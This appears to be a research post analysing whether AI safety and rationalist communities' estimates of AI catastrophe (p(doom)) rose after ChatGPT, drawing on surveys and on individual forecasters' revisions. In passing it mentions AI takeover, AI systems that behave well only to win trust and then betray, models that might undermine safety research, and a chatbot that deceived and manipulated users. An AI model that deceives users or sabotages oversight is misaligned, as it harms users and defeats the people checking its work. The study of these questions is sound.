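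The evidence that MIRI's leaders became more candid is better dated. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and that this had not worked any better than anything else he had tried. Bensinger, writing after the post appeared, did not think the range of views at MIRI had changed much since his survey in May 2021. The September 2021 chat also contains the post's central ideas. Most likely, MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope by the end of 2020 or soon after, and over the next 18 months mainly became more willing to talk about it. This interpretation relies heavily on what insiders said afterwards, since neither Yudkowsky nor Soares published regular estimates. But whether they became more pessimistic or just more candid, the change came before ChatGPT.

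MIRI's next strategy update, published after ChatGPT's release, also suggests that the chatbot did not make its leaders despair. Overall, they thought the situation looked slightly less bleak than it had a year earlier. MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic about the technology, but that the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected, which encouraged its turn towards policy work.

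### Why MIRI can't stand in for the community

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues commented on the April post that most people who worked full-time on AI alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky did. The colleague was warning against treating MIRI's statements as the community's, which is easy to do because MIRI is unusually visible.

The 2021 survey shows how little a change at MIRI could affect a wider group's average. The five respondents who named MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% to the misalignment question. Suppose all five had become almost certain of catastrophe and answered 99%:

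- Their answers would add up to 495 percentage points instead of 400.
- Spread over all 44 respondents, the extra 95 points would raise the mean by about 2 points, from 40% to 42%.
- The median would stay at 30%, because all five were already above it.

If these five people lost all hope, the results of a survey of the field would therefore barely change, even if their pessimism dominated what the public heard from the field.

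Rationalists could also borrow MIRI's language without sharing its estimate. The speaker in Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, written for a midwinter gathering of rationalists, says the phrase "death with dignity" helps clear the mind, but officially sides with Christiano and others who think humanity's chances are "pretty good". The April post's upvotes are also hard to interpret. One reader, baffled by how many it had received, asked people to explain theirs. Someone who thought Yudkowsky was far too pessimistic might still have upvoted him for being honest.

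The post may still have changed some people's estimates. One reader wrote that it had helped convince them that nobody knew how to solve alignment and that they should try to solve it themselves. If many others reacted the same way, the community could have become more worried between April and November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The difference between a 2021 survey and a 2023 survey would combine the effects of MIRI's publications and ChatGPT.

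## Repeating the measurement in the communities after 2022

Nobody appears to have put the 2020 or 2021 survey questions to a similar group of specialists after ChatGPT's release. The nearest substitute is a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. LessWrong's surveys cover the wider rationalist community, and their organisers have asked about global catastrophe for many years. The EA Survey covers effective altruists, but it measures which causes they think deserve priority. All three are easy to misread as evidence of how p(doom) changed.

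### The Summit survey of February 2026

Before the event, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to have them published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine respondents (15%) answered 70% or more.

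Those nine respondents raise the mean substantially. Their answers add up to between 630 percentage points (if all nine said 70%) and 855 (if all nine said 95%). The mean of the other 50 answers is between 23% and 28%, close to the median for the whole group.

A median of 25% is two and a half times the 2020 survey's 10%, but it lies between the 20% and 30% in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. Whether specialists appear to have become more worried therefore depends on which figure is used as the baseline.

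The Summit question's wording also differs from both earlier surveys. It doesn't mention AI, so it covers extinction from any cause, which tends to raise the estimates. One respondent, who thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Two other differences tend to lower the estimates. The question stops at 2100, while the headline medians from 2020 and 2021 had no time limit, and it leaves out futures in which people stay in charge but waste most of humanity's potential.

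Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century probably explains little of the spread. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2033, and the latest date anyone gave was 2045. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 will usually think it very likely by 2100, so these risk estimates are close to being conditional on AGI.

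Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. Most of the disagreement between a respondent at 5% and one at 95% must be about something else, presumably what happens once AGI exists. If respondents to a repeat survey expect AGI even sooner, the higher chance of AGI before 2100 could no longer add much to their risk estimates.

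### Who was invited

The most prominent objection in the comments was about the guest list. One commenter wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for people who share the outlook of one social circle, centred on Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an Oxford building used by EA organisations. The commenter guessed that this circle represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, have them read memos by central figures, poll them, and report the result as agreement among leaders.

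An organiser accepted that the description of the guest list was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the commenter had overstated the memos' influence. The organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes soon after the memo platform opened. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they didn't have complete data on this.

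The reply is fairly persuasive about the memos. The disputed memos promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power, so they are more likely to have influenced answers about funding than answers about the overall risk. The organiser conceded the criticism about how guests were selected, which matters more for the risk estimate.

Another commenter thought this concession missed the point, because several groups that worry about existential risk don't belong to that circle. The commenter listed MIRI, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee judged that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

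Better representation could have moved the average either way. If the organisers had added ten people from MIRI's circle who all answered 90%, the mean would have risen from 34% to 42%. Ten sceptical academics who all answered 2% would have lowered it to 29%. In both cases the median would have moved only five places along the sorted list of answers, which is a good reason to prefer the median when people disagree about who should have been invited.

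The same commenter objected to calling the respondents leaders. They would describe only a few people in each group as leading thinkers, so a survey of an event as large as the Summit averages those people's answers with many others. *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) announcement of an earlier Summit, lends this some support. CEA expected about 160 people and wanted a mix of those who work on the risks directly and those who support the field. It wrote that it was not trying to gather the people doing the highest-value work. If the 2026 event was about the same size, the 59 published answers come from little more than a third of attendees.

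Like the 2020 and 2021 surveys, this one misses people who think AGI is too distant or too harmless to build a career around. Comparing the years may not cancel out this bias, because the earlier surveyors wrote to researchers at named organisations, while the Summit's organisers chose guests for a meeting.

No earlier results for the 2026 question seem to have been published, so the 2026 figures can't show a past trend, though they could be the starting point for a future one. Earlier Summits could have provided a better comparison. CEA held one in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, but mentioned no survey in its announcement. The organisers of another 2023 meeting, the Meta Coordination Forum, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies, but they asked mainly which skills and infrastructure the field lacked and how it should relate to effective altruism.

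### Disempowerment and the limits of a small poll

Several Summit respondents explained how they had interpreted "permanent human disempowerment", and their interpretations differed. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like those alive today remained. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third asked how much control most people have even now over what they do with their time.

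Estimates of the chance of extinction can be much lower than estimates of the chance of disempowerment. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Buck Shlegeris put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from AI takeover.

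In late 2025, an EA Forum user ran an informal poll on what people mean by doom. The poll listed eleven outcomes, roughly from worst to best, starting with a catastrophe of suffering and human extinction and ending with a future in which everyone becomes much better off but inequality grows. The outcomes in between included futures in which AGI takes control without bloodshed and human welfare rises rapidly. Respondents chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

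Only 12 people answered the next question, which was about the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life if AGI is built. Their median answer was 15%. Because most respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom, the poll also treated 15% as the median p(doom).

The result of 17 out of 21 is less fragile than the median of 12 answers. If the 21 people were a random sample of EA Forum users, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be about 60% to 92%, which is a clear majority even at the low end. For the median, the equivalent interval runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, which covers two thirds of the answers. For the median of the Summit's 59 answers, it runs from the 22nd-lowest to the 38th, which covers fewer than a third.

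The poll's respondents were not a random sample. Its author also advertised it on LessWrong after several days and saw a few more responses soon afterwards, so some answers probably came from there. One reader counted 25 question marks in the "quick poll" and thought a proper answer would take many hours. The poll's length may explain why participation fell from 21 to 12 after the first question, and to between five and seven on each of the last three. People who persist with a long poll about doom may well have stronger views on the subject than those who give up.

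One respondent put the chance of mass loss of life at 15% and the chance of disempowerment without it at 60%, so their p(doom) is 15% if the definition covers only the first and 75% if it covers both. The poll's 15% and the Summit's 25% do not show that worry rose over the winter, because the poll's figure, unlike the Summit's, excludes disempowerment without mass loss of life and assumes that AGI is built.

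### A false trend in the LessWrong surveys

LessWrong's surveys have a longer history, but participation has varied widely. The 2016 survey received 3,083 responses, the 2017 survey about 300, and the 2020 survey 61. There were 186 responses in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The last large survey before ChatGPT was therefore the one from 2016. The probability questions are unlabelled in the 2016 data file available to the current organiser, who assumed that they came in the same order as in previous years.

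The question in these surveys covers any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unlike p(doom), it includes an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI, and it excludes an AI takeover that left most people alive.

The published results for this question are:

- 2023, under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risk": median 65%, mean 57.6%, from 493 answers.
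- 2024, under the heading "Global catastrophic risk, fixed": median 30%, mean 38.7%, from 236 answers.

The mean answer among LessWrong users fell by 18.9 points in a single year, which, taken at face value, means they became far less worried. If each year's answers are treated as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The fall is more than seven times that, so it would easily pass a routine significance test.

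The fall comes almost entirely from the wording. In 2023, despite the heading, respondents gave the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. The organiser noticed the contradiction when writing up the results. The 2024 question asked for the probability that humanity would "NOT make it to 2100" without one, so its figures are chances of catastrophe rather than survival.

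To compare them, we subtract the 2023 answers from 100%. This also swaps the upper and lower quartiles, because the highest estimates of survival become the lowest estimates of catastrophe.

| | 2023 as published (no catastrophe) | 2023 turned round (catastrophe) | 2024 as published (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 65% | 35% | 30% |
| Upper quartile | 80% | 70% | 65% |
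| Mean | 57.6% | 42.4% | 38.7% |

The median fell by 5 points, not 35. The mean fell by 3.7 points, about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. Someone who made the opposite mistake and read both editions as asking about survival would conclude that the median chance of catastrophe had doubled from 35% to 70%.

The survey's other questions provide a check that doesn't depend on the exact wording. Ten more probability questions appeared in both years, on subjects such as alien life, God, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and whether we live in a simulation. None of their means moved by more than about 4 points. A 19-point fall in one question while the rest barely moved is a reason to suspect the question before looking for a change in opinion. If one year's answers to that question are reversed, the fall is 3.7 points, which is in line with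 the others.

The corrected comparison still has a weakness, because some people in 2023 may have answered the heading, giving the chance of catastrophe, instead of the question, which asked for the chance of survival. If the true mean chance of catastrophe was below 50%, these mistakes would on average make the group look more worried once we subtracted the answers from 100%. Suppose that respondents in 2023 had the same average belief as those in 2024, a 38.7% chance of catastrophe. Those who read the question correctly would then have given an average of 61.3%, and those who answered the heading would have given an average of 38.7%, which is 22.6 points lower. The published mean was 3.7 points below 61.3%, so about 16% of respondents (3.7 / 22.6) would have had to misread the question to explain the whole remaining difference.

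That is a lot of people, but the contradiction between the heading and the question was easy to miss. The 2024 wording could also be misread because it contains two negatives, and one reader asked the organiser to rewrite it without any.

For the editions before 2023, the organiser noted that the heading had changed from existential risk to global catastrophic risk, but did not mention any reversal of the question. The earlier figures therefore also appear to be chances of survival. Anyone extending the series backwards should still check the original form for each year, because the heading may not show whether a figure is the chance of survival or of catastrophe.

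The near-stable result across the 2023 and 2024 surveys suggests that respondents' estimates of the total risk of a disaster on this scale did not rise sharply in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Both surveys took place after the release, so they can't show how estimates changed when ChatGPT appeared. The result also can't show that worry about AI in particular stayed constant, since respondents may have become more worried about AI and less worried about something else.

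Answers to one LessWrong survey question about AI did change a great deal. The question asks when the singularity will occur, which is roughly the point at which technological progress becomes too fast to predict, usually expected to happen because of AI. The organiser found the wording almost unchanged from year to year. The median answer in 2022 was earlier than the lower quartile in 2016, so at least half of the 2022 respondents gave dates that would have been among the earliest quarter in 2016. The median was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. The gap in usable data between 2016 and 2022 makes it unclear when the shift to earlier dates occurred.

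### The EA Survey measures priorities

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the EA community, runs the EA Survey, in which effective altruists rate how much priority the community should give to several causes. During the second half of the 2010s, the ratings for AI risk rose while those for global poverty fell. Effective altruists were therefore giving AI risk more priority well before ChatGPT, but the ratings don't measure whether they also thought catastrophe had become more likely.

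A priority rating depends not only on the size of a risk but also on how much extra money or effort would reduce it, how many people are already working on it, and how much the respondent cares about future generations. The rating can therefore change even when the respondent's probability estimate doesn't. Suppose someone put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% in both 2015 and 2020. In 2015 they gave AI risk a middling priority because they couldn't see what a donor could usefully fund, but by 2020 there were research groups to support and jobs to apply for, so they gave it the highest rating. Ratings are also partly relative, so AI risk may move up a ranking because people have become less enthusiastic about another cause.

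The Summit survey includes both kinds of question, and the answers diverge. Respondents' median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. The organisers also asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, and scored the replies from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Only 15% of respondents named technical AI safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of 14.

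The attendees' comments suggest that their score for misaligned AI takeover had reasons other than a belief that a takeover was unlikely. One respondent wrote that all the listed issues were extremely important and that their answers mainly reflected which were most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they expected national security agencies to deal with it. The commenter who objected to the guest list also suspected that respondents had interpreted the question in two ways. Some may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where every increase requires a cut elsewhere.

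Priorities are related to beliefs about AI. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. But an average of −0.14 could come from people who think the risk is small, or from people who think it is large and already receives most of the field's attention. The EA Survey's ratings are ambiguous in the same way. Without a separate question about probability, a rise in the priority respondents give AI risk doesn't show whether or how much their p(doom) rose.

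## Checking whether the same people changed their minds

Surveys of these communities reached a different mix of people each time, so a change in the average may reflect only who replied. Following named individuals avoids this problem, but few people answer the same question twice. A person's two estimates can show a change of mind only if they cover the same outcome and the same period.

Published revisions probably also overstate how often people change their minds, because someone whose estimate has stayed the same has little reason to announce it.

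### Carlsmith's estimate doubled before ChatGPT

Joe Carlsmith's revision is the easiest to interpret because he added it to his own report and kept the outcome and date the same. In April 2021, he estimated the risk by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, he had raised that estimate to over 10%.

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that fairly soon after releasing the report, he had realised the 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI systems by 2070, so the 5% implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived, and about 92% confidence of avoiding it. He didn't expect to feel that confident when facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He accepted that new evidence might have justified more than doubling his estimate, but thought he might just have been wrong in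 2021.

The essay also gives a way to judge how surprising a revision is. Someone with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Suppose Carlsmith had thought in 2021 that there was a 60% chance he would later say 10%. His expected future estimate would have been at least 6%, so he should already have said at least 6% instead of 5%. By this rule, a doubling from 5% to 10% is fairly ordinary, but a rise from 1% to 50% is surprising, since the person should have given it at most a 2% chance.

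Carlsmith wrote that the language models of 2022 and 2023 did not greatly surprise him intellectually, because he had expected fast progress. But he said he had become more worried at a gut level over the six months or so before the essay, a period he described as a move from the abstract to the concrete. He suspected this was a mistake, since he could have predicted most of what he saw and worried about it in advance.

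When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he gave no time limit, so it doesn't show whether his estimate had changed since 2022. But he also wrote that a year of research to work out the most promising plan for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic, so he did become more worried at some point after ChatGPT, though by an unknown amount.

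In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he reported that a more optimistic group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, had put the probability of the same catastrophe at 1%. He had not moved his own estimate heavily toward theirs.

### Christiano's numbers rose because the question changed

In August 2019, Paul Christiano said in an AI Impacts interview (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*) that the alignment problem had about "10% doominess". In spring 2023, newspapers reported that he saw a 50% chance of doom. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that his estimate of the risk had risen fivefold.

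When the interviewers asked what he meant by 10% doominess, Christiano said that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation. This expected loss equals the probability of failure multiplied by the share of the future's value that failure would destroy. If failure destroyed half of that value, an expected loss of 10% would mean a 20% chance of failure. He also counted only cases in which people tried to build an AI that did what they wanted and ended up with one that wasn't trying to do so.

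In a December 2021 podcast interview, he used the same measure and put the expected loss at 10% or 20% (Filan, 2021). That may be a small rise from 2019 or no real change, because in the 2019 interview he called his numbers very made up and said his answers varied more from day to day than his views did.

His April 2023 breakdown gave probabilities instead. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by the smarter systems that those would build in turn. To compare these with the 2021 figure, we need to know how much of the future's value a takeover would destroy. Christiano had told Filan that the worst alignment failure would destroy close to 100%, but not quite all of it. If an average takeover destroyed 80%, then:

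- 15% × 80% = an expected loss of 12%
- 22% × 80% = an expected loss of about 18%

Both results fall within the 10–20% range from 2021 and stay there for any average loss between about 67% and 91%, so Christiano could have written the 2023 breakdown without having changed his mind about alignment.

The breakdown's largest number, 46%, covers any way in which humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides it into 22% for takeover, 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. More than half of the 46% therefore lies outside the question Christiano answered in 2019 and 2021. He was already worried about some of these other failures in 2021, though he hadn't put a number on them. He told Filan he was scared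 that AI would change how people think about what they want, and that humanity might not get a second try.

The 50% came from a podcast Christiano recorded at about the same time as the breakdown. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the chance of doom was "maybe" getting up to 50-50 shortly after AI systems reach human level, which is a conditional estimate. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he also said on the podcast that there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that would end with many or most humans dead. Comparing this figure with his 10–20% from 2021 would suggest that his estimate hadn't changed. That comparison also mixes two measures, but its conclusion is probably closer to the truth than a fivefold rise.

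Even people who knew the field well could be wrong about someone else's estimate. One reader of the April breakdown, whose own estimate was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised to find that their estimates were closer together than that.

### Pairs that can't be compared

Buck Shlegeris's two estimates don't show whether his overall estimate rose or fell, because they cover different time periods. Before 2021 he put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 50%, with no time limit. In 2026 he put the probability of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. If he counts takeover as an existential catastrophe, his 2026 probability with no time limit must be at least about 35%, but it could be below or above 50%.

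Rohin Shah has not published a later estimate to compare with his 2019 one. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* restated Shah's 2019 view as 90% confidence that AI will be safe by default. That leaves a 10% chance of failure, but Shah was considering only AI systems that work against humans, so an estimate covering every kind of AI catastrophe would be higher.

Some other well-known figures have no matching estimate from before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander put his p(doom) at about 33% in March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70% in 2024. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who argue that AI is easy to control, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1% in late 2023. People disagreed widely after ChatGPT, but we can't tell from these single estimates who had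 changed their minds.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021: about 5%, catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 2022: over 10%, same outcome and date | Up, before ChatGPT |
| Carlsmith | 2022: over 10%, as above | 2025: "double-digit", loss of humanity's entire future, no time limit | Not comparable, though he says he became more pessimistic |
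| Christiano | 2019: 10% expected loss from misaligned AI, no time limit | 2021: 10–20% expected loss, no time limit | Level or slightly up, before ChatGPT |
| Christiano | 2021: 10–20% expected loss, as above | 2023: 22% probability of AI takeover, no time limit | Not comparable, but consistent with no change |
| Shlegeris | Before 2021: 50%, existential catastrophe from AI, no time limit | 2026: about 35%, AI takeover within ten years | Not comparable |
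| Shah | 2019: about 10%, AI that works against humans, no time limit given | None | No pair |
| Alexander | None | 2023: about 33%, p(doom), no time limit | No pair |
| Kokotajlo | None | 2024: 70%, destruction of or catastrophic harm to humanity, no time limit | No pair |
| Belrose and Pope | None | 2023: about 1%, catastrophic AI takeover, no time limit | No pair |

None of these people has comparable estimates from before and after ChatGPT's release. The only clear numerical rise is Carlsmith's, and it came before the release. Many less prominent people may have changed their views afterwards. In 2023 an EA Forum commenter wrote that they knew a lot of people who had shortened their timelines or raised their p(doom) in the past few months. The claim is plausible but secondhand, and it doesn't separate expecting AI sooner from thinking it more dangerous.

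### Why people moved up or down

People's stated reasons can provide evidence that their estimates alone don't. Carlsmith mentioned the speed of progress and the race between companies. People who worried about AI had long feared a race, and in the months after ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "Code Red" over AI and Microsoft's chief executive announced that the race was starting that day. One reader of Christiano's breakdown likewise named the developing race between large organisations and the world's response to COVID-19 as reasons for greater pessimism.

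The same reader saw small reasons for hope in some reactions to that spring's public warnings about AI. Other people gave the political response more weight. In a 2023 forecasting project, six participants who were worried about AI lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention the risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4. MIRI's leaders, though extremely pessimistic, also found the public response encouraging. A powerful new model can therefore lower someone's estimate if it alarms other people enough that they act.

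The technical case for low risk starts with the observation that language models mostly do what people ask. Belrose and Pope argued that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a human being. Developers can read and change every number inside the model, run it as many times as they like, and train it directly towards the behaviour they want. Parents and employers shape people's behaviour with much cruder tools. Belrose and Pope also argued that models pick up human values early, because their training text is full of them. They expected each generation of controllable AI systems to help control the next, even when those systems are very capable.

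A developer who can read every number in a model may still not understand what the model is doing, which weakens this argument. The main disagreement, though, is about whether control carries over from one generation to the next. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith considers almost the same plan and finds it frightening. He thinks humanity's best hope, unless it gets lucky, is to have AI systems that are not yet superintelligent do a huge amount of safety research quickly. People would have little experience with these systems and would find it harder and harder to check their work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine the research. He also thinks the most important failures would leave no chance to learn and try again. If he's right about that, the good behaviour of today's models is only weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

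Optimists had related arguments well before ChatGPT. In 2019, Christiano described several "saving throws", or last chances to escape harm. There might turn out to be no serious problem. If there was one, people might cope by trying obvious things, solve it on paper beforehand, or decide not to build the dangerous systems. Christiano thought partial success at several of these might be enough. Shah expected machine-learning researchers to work on the problem once they saw more evidence of it. Neither argument depended on language models, so people who find either one convincing today did not necessarily become less worried because of ChatGPT.

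Christiano also said in 2019 that he could change his mind depending on whether AI systems behaved well only to win people's trust and betray them later, and whether simple human oversight would catch this. Carlsmith noted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had deceived and manipulated users in February 2023, but he didn't think this kind of deception mattered most. So people could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same chatbots. Those who had expected AI systems to misunderstand plain requests had reason to worry less, but the chatbots' fluency was a reason for concern to anyone who had thought it was decades away.

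### New members can raise the average

A group's average estimate can rise even if nobody in it changes their mind. If a community has 100 members whose estimates average 20%, and 100 people join whose estimates average 40%, the community's average rises to 30% without anyone changing their estimate.

The community's average estimate can rise while everyone in it becomes less worried. If the original members' average falls from 20% to 18%, and an equal number of newcomers go from an average of 44% before they joined to 40% afterward, the community's average rises from 20% to 29%.

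If nobody leaves, we can separate the two effects:

change in average = change among existing members + newcomers' share × (newcomers' average − existing members' new average)

In the second example, existing members contribute −2 points, and newcomers contribute 0.5 × (40 − 18) = +11 points. The total is +9.

The size of the effect depends on how many people joined, and the 2023 LessWrong survey gives some idea of that. The 525 respondents who said when they had found the community had done so a median of 5 years earlier and a mean of 6. The published percentages for each length of membership add up to 111%, so the table below recalculates them from the counts.

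| Years since finding the community | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 290 | 55% |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 143 | 27% |
| More than 10, under 15 | 63 | 12% |
| 15 or more | 29 | 6% |

More than half the respondents had found the community within about the previous five years, so a comparison with the large 2016 survey would involve mostly different people. A comparison that starts just before ChatGPT is less affected by this turnover. Anyone who found the community after the release had been in it for little more than a year, and no more than about a quarter of respondents reported less than 2 years, the lower quartile.

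If newcomers made up a quarter of the group in the invented example, with existing members staying at 20% and newcomers averaging 40%, the overall average would rise only to 25%. For newcomers alone to raise it by 10 points, they would have to average 60%, three times the existing members' average.

There is also little sign that news coverage brought many alarmed people into the survey. Only five respondents said they had found LessWrong through a newspaper or other news source that was positive about it. The most common route among people who had arrived in the past five years was still Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, followed by Scott Alexander's blog. But people who arrived by the old routes could have started worrying about AI before they came, and newcomers may have been less likely to complete a long community survey. The best test would be to compare the risk estimates of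 newer and older members in the same year.

### Shorter timelines can raise the risk by a given date

The average risk estimate can also rise because the same people come to expect powerful AI sooner. In the earlier example, raising the chance of AGI by 2100 from 50% to 90% raised the risk from 10% to 18%, even though the chance of catastrophe given AGI stayed at 20%.

A comparison in Carlsmith's essay, suggested by the AI researcher Katja Grace, shows why this is reasonable. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile down the river. If you get there and see no sign, your risk rises to 10%. You have learned nothing about how big the waterfall is, and you could have predicted that your estimate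 would probably go up.

Even if you become certain the waterfall exists, your risk can't go above 10% unless you also change your mind about its size. Similarly, shorter timelines alone can't raise someone's estimate of AI risk above their probability of catastrophe given powerful AI.

This gives us a way to check Carlsmith's revision. *AI probability trees* lists the probabilities that he assigned to his six premises in 2021:

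65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%

The first number is the chance that suitably advanced AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070. If we raise it to 100% and leave the others unchanged, the result is 7.9%. His 2022 estimate was over 10%, so shorter timelines can't explain the whole change. He must also have come to think that such AI would be more dangerous, which fits his own explanation.

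This effect can be largest in estimates with short time limits. In 2021 Christiano gave Filan rough probabilities for when AI would be able to do most of what humans do, but much faster, and would then take over most jobs. The table combines these with an invented 20% chance of catastrophe before the deadline if such AI arrives.

| Time limit | Chance of such AI, Christiano 2021 | Risk if the conditional chance is 20% | Highest risk that shorter timelines alone could produce |
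|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5–10% | 1–2% | 20% |
| 20 years | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 40 years | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Even if the person's view of how dangerous AI is stayed the same, their estimate could rise at least tenfold with a ten-year limit, but only double with a forty-year limit. An estimate with no time limit would barely change if the person already believed that such AI would arrive eventually.

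The August 2020 survey of specialists asked about AI risk within 50 years and at any point in time, and the median estimates were 5% and 10%. If researchers repeated the survey and the 50-year median had risen to 9% while the other had stayed at 10%, respondents would most likely be expecting AI sooner. If both medians had doubled, respondents would probably have come to see AI as more dangerous.

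Real people may not keep the two factors separate. Christiano said in 2019 that his expected loss of 10% would be higher if AI came soon. Earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and may mean that companies are racing, so someone could reasonably raise their estimates of both factors at once. Surveyors could check for this by asking about each factor as well as the overall risk.

### Linking LessWrong's answers across years

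LessWrong's survey could become a true panel because it already includes an ID key. The current organiser kept the key partly because it sometimes lets researchers compare the same person's answers across years. In 2023, 166 of the 540 people who answered the question (31%) said they had taken an earlier edition. The organiser has expressed interest in whether people become more rational with time in the community, but the key could also be used to check whether they became more worried about AI.

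Even a fairly small panel could be useful. If each person's answer varies randomly by about 15 percentage points between occasions, which is roughly how much Christiano said his own figures vary, the difference between two answers from one person would vary by about 21 points. With 50 people, the standard error of the average change would be 21 / √50 ≈ 3 points, so the panel could detect an average shift of about 6 points. With 20 people, the shift would have to be about 9 or 10 points. If people also changed their minds by different amounts, the smallest detectable shift would be somewhat larger in both cases.

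Linked answers could also show how many people in 2023 answered the misleading heading instead of the question about global catastrophe. Someone who believed the risk was 30% and understood both surveys would have entered 70% in 2023, as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and 30% in 2024. Someone with the same belief who answered the heading in 2023 would have entered 30% both times. If many people gave the same low or high number in both years, misreading would be a better explanation than a sudden change of opinion.

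To measure ChatGPT's effect, though, a panel needs answers from before and after the release. The 2020 survey was very small, and answers to the 2022 edition are a usable baseline only if people gave them before 30 November. The 2016 edition was far larger, and nearly half of the 2023 respondents had found the community more than five years earlier, so it offers the best chance of many matches if enough people used the same key both times. But the survey question covers catastrophes from any cause, so even a large panel could show only whether the same people became more worried about the future in general, not whether AI was the reason.

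## Telling advocacy apart from estimates: the calls for a pause

Few named people gave comparable estimates before and after ChatGPT, but many took a public position on whether AI development should slow down. In 2022, hardly anyone in the rationalist or EA communities campaigned for a slowdown. By late 2025, more than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This change does not by itself show that p(doom) rose steeply, because the people who led it mostly gave other reasons for it, and at least one of them was no more worried than the typical specialist.

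### An idea that people had dismissed

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had never seriously considered trying to slow it down. They had spent 15 years on the extremely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet they thought it unrealistic to persuade enough people to hold back.

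Grace had heard many reasons for this. One was that slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the lead to someone worse. Others were that worldwide coordination looked impossible, and that AI researchers, many of them friends of the safety community, might see the attempt as a betrayal. She cited Yudkowsky as someone who had worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading AI companies.

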